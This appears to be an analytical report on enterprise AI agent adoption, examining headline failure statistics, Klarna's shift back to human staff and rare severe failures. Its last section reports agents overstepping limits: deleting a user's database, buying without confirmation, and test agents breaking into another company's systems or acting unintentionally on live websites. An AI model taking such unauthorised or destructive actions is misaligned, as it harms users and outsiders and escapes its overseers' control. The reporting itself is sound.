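The cosmetics company L'Oréal lets shoppers at its YSL Beauty and Kiehl's brands use AI to track orders and get answers, while its human advisers use AI for jobs such as issuing discount codes. Issuing a code used to take an adviser about 15 screens and ten minutes, but now the adviser types a request. The company's AI tools cut the time per case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

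*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse 138 conference talks by people who build agents. It found that errors had damaged users' confidence, and that teams increasingly responded by starting with simple tasks and giving agents more autonomy in stages.

### What the headline failure figures measure

Four widely quoted figures seem to show companies giving up on AI:

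| Headline | Evidence | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI (2025) | 52 interviews, 153 survey answers, 300 public projects | Project NANDA, linked to MIT, which develops infrastructure for agents |
| Companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 (2025) | Analysts' forecast | Gartner, which sells advice to technology buyers |
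| 74% have withdrawn a customer-service agent (2026) | Survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders | Sinch, which sells communications services |
| Support for unreviewed changes by agents fell from 75% to 56% (2026) | Separate surveys in July and August | VentureBeat, a technology news site |

*The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease and colleagues, found that 5% of organisations had put an AI tool built for a particular task into production with a marked and lasting benefit. News reports often turned the remaining 95% into a claim that 95% of AI pilots fail. But only 20% of organisations had piloted such a tool, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. For general chatbots, the success figure was 40% of organisations. The study relied on what executives and users reported, not on company accounts, and gathered its survey answers at industry conferences. The 95% figure also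 doesn't show how many tools failed because the AI made mistakes.

Even when a pilot is correctly counted as a failure, that may not be bad news, since companies run pilots to find out cheaply what doesn't work. Lorica reports that Wood Mackenzie, an energy research company, found that 88% of its AI trials had never reached widespread use. The company responded by building a shared platform so its teams could develop and run more agents.

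Gartner's 40% cancellation figure is a prediction. The poll published alongside it asked 3,412 webinar attendees how much their companies had invested in agents, not whether they had cancelled any. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma attributes the cancellations to unclear business value, rising costs and weak risk controls, according to ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about*. Inaccurate agents could contribute to all three, but so could poorly chosen projects. Verma also says companies' interest in putting agents into production is accelerating. Gartner expects the average very large company to have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, so it doesn't expect cancellations to stop their spread.

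Sinch asked companies whether they had rolled back or shut down an AI agent because of a governance failure, meaning a breakdown in their control over it. The main reasons for doing so were exposed customer data (31%), false statements or brand damage (22%) and the lack of an auditable record (16%), according to ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*. Yet 98% were increasing their spending on AI, and 62% had customer-service agents running.

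TechRadar's *Many firms are already having to roll back AI customer service tools* makes clear that the 74% had withdrawn at least one agent, not necessarily all of them, so the figure depends partly on how many agents each company has. If each agent had a 13% chance of withdrawal, 75% of companies with ten agents would have withdrawn at least one, as would 81% of companies with twelve. Sinch found that 81% of companies with mature safeguards had withdrawn an agent, and argues that they notice failures sooner. That may be right, but these companies may simply have more agents. Sinch, itself a communications supplier, also says that such suppliers should provide many of the safeguards companies now build themselves.

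VentureBeat asked companies about agents' changes to live software and systems, rather than customer service. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 32% of companies with autonomous agents let them make some of these changes on the basis of automatic tests alone, and 24% were working to allow this within a year. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42%.

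A change that large in one month is suspicious. The two surveys reached different people, all of whom chose to take part, and August's 140 respondents included more executives with the final say on buying AI. But the figure also fell among those executives alone, from 88% to 61%, so the changed mix doesn't explain all of the drop. The survey didn't establish why companies became more cautious, and in August most still allowed or planned to allow some unreviewed changes.

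VentureBeat also found that, in the past year, 61% of companies that test before release had an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers. This is better evidence of unreliability than any of the four headlines, though it doesn't show how often each agent failed.

### Klarna and the return of human staff

The Swedish payments company Klarna is probably the best-known business to have replaced people with AI and then changed its mind. In early 2024 it launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models and said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Fortune (2024), by December Klarna had stopped hiring, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had presented its results through an AI version of himself to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs.

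In 2025 Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Siemiatkowski admitted that the company had gone too far in using its chatbot to cut costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. He also said the headlines about a retreat were wrong. In an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, he said the chatbot was still handling about 1.3 million requests a month, the work of about 800 people, and the new staff were for more demanding conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced.

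Klarna's AI assistant kept taking on a larger share of the work. By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. The same article quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who said Klarna had "overpivoted". Klarna reversed its plan to do without people but kept the AI.

Customer Experience Dive says that Klarna laid people off. But according to CX Foundation (2026), Siemiatkowski says that nobody at the company lost their job, and that it used less outsourcing and did not replace people who left. His statement would not cover outsourced agents who lost work. He now says that AI will not fully replace human customer service.

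He still expects Klarna to shrink from 3,000 staff to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year, according to Fortune (2026). With no hiring, the company would fall below 2,000 in two years and to about 1,200 in four. Klarna could therefore replace up to about half of the people who leave and still meet his forecast.

The numbers all come from Klarna, which went public in September 2025 and had reason to impress investors. They measure how many requests were handled, but not how many problems were solved. At 1.3 million requests a month, each of the 800 people would have dealt with about 75 every working day, or one every six or seven minutes, which suggests mostly short questions. CX Foundation warns that customer-service teams put too much weight on measures such as containment, the share of contacts that never reach a person, including those where the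 customer gives up in frustration.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut more than 40 customer-service jobs in 2025 and used an AI voice bot instead, but call volume rose and the bank reversed the cuts, according to Thubron in *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI*.

In a survey of 2,000 American hiring managers by the staffing company Robert Half, 32% said their organisation had cut a job mainly because of AI or automation and later hired someone for the same role. Robert Half earns its money from hiring, and the figure includes organisations that refilled only one of the many jobs they cut. Among those that rehired, 40% cited knowledge that AI could not replace and 38% cited a greater need for oversight than they had expected, IBTimes UK reports.

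If Klarna's AI assistant suddenly stopped working, the company would have to find the equivalent of 853 people to replace it, and customers would wait a long time for answers until it found them. Customers could still pay for their shopping, so they depend on the assistant much less than Klarna does. Outsourcing firms could probably rebuild the old service within months if they still had trained staff.

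### Rare, severe failures

An agent that performs well on average can still do serious harm, as when one deleted Jason Lemkin's database. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and that a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The sum was small, but a company that is liable for its agent's statements has more reason to limit them.

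Even rare failures happen regularly when an agent handles many conversations. If an agent handled 1.3 million conversations a month and revealed another customer's data in one of every 100,000, it would do so 13 times a month. By the same calculation as for driverless cars, about 300,000 conversations without such a failure would be enough to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. An agent that busy would complete them in about a week. These failures are harder to recognise than car crashes, however, because someone has to read the conversation to see that the agent revealed the wrong person's address.

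Until 2026, the harm from AI agents usually fell on the company using them or on its customers. In July of that year, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, AI developers may have to pay for more of the harm to outsiders, which the invoice example suggests would make them more cautious. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as this month. Some lawyers argue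 that the European Union's AI Act exempts research and so doesn't cover such tests.

The companies have changed how they test models more than how they sell them. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, although it called the impact of the unintended actions minimal. In September, Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they supported greater caution, Plumb reports. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless released new models in November.

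VentureBeat's August survey came a few weeks after the July break-in, which may have made some companies more cautious, but before Amodei's appeal and Anthropic's disclosure. Regulators could have a larger effect. Since August the Commission has had the power to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and to fine its developer. If it restricted a model, European companies using that model would have to move their agents to another one or switch them off, however well the agents had been working.
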